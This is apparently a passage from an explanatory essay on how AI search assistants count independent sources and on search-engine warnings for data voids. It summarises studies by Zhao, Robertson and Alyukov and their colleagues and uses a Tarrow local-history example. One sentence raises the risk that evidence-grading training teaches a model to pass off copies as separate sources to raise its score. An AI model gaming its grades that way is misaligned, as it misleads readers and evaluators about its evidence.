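The notice is reliable only if the system counts independent sources correctly. In a third of the answers that Zhao and colleagues audited, Yuanbao cited several pages with one origin, so a system that counted links would have omitted a notice the reader needed. They trained a small model to recognise such cases and used its scores to train another model to write answers from a fixed set of pages. The share of answers that reached the top three of seven grades for handling evidence rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. The grades measure how well an answer represents its evidence, so an answer that repeats a false claim from two independent sources can still score well.

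This kind of training could teach a model to raise its score by presenting copies as separate sources. When every supporting page goes back to one origin, no honest answer can get above the third grade. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions where this could happen.

A search engine can also warn about the whole page of results. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search engines display warnings for data voids and pass those warnings on to the chatbots that use their results. They did not test this, and Google's experience shows that such warnings are hard to apply consistently.

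Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million searches through Google three times between October 2023 and September 2024. They took the search terms from social media posts that urged people to look something up. About 1% of searches produced a warning, and nearly all of those warnings said no result matched the search well. The warning that the results might not be reliable appeared for 0.021% of searches in the first round and 0.015% in the second, and did not appear in the third. The average quality of the websites in the results had barely improved, so Robertson and colleagues suspect Google dropped the warning. By their classifier's estimate, there were 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as warnings.

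The reliability warning was also unstable. When the researchers repeated the searches every few hours in June 2024, an average of 3.2% of the searches that had shown a warning no longer showed it at the next check. The warning never appeared when someone restricted a search to a single site, even if that site had the lowest possible quality score.

Neither warning would apply to the page about Tarrow, because it matches the search well and a careful local-history site could have a good quality score. An assistant would need a warning based on how many independent sources cover the question. Google's 2026 rule against manipulating AI answers wouldn't help either, because the page's error is an honest one.

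Warnings can also reduce trust in true claims. Robertson and colleagues cite research suggesting that a notice about a source's unknown reputation may slightly lower readers' trust in accurate sources. If assistants put a notice on every answer with a single source, readers might also start to ignore it.

The remaining option is to publish reliable material where there is none. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill data voids in advance, and call for more support for journalism and academic research. Full Fact's comparison of chatbot answers before and after it published fact checks is good evidence that chatbots often use such material once it exists. This remedy doesn't require chatbots to discard any true claims, but somebody has to do the research and guess which questions people will ask.

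For Tarrow, an archivist would have to look up the workshop register. A search might miss a scan of it, so the archivist would also have to publish a plain sentence stating that Edvin Tarrow served his apprenticeship in Utrecht.
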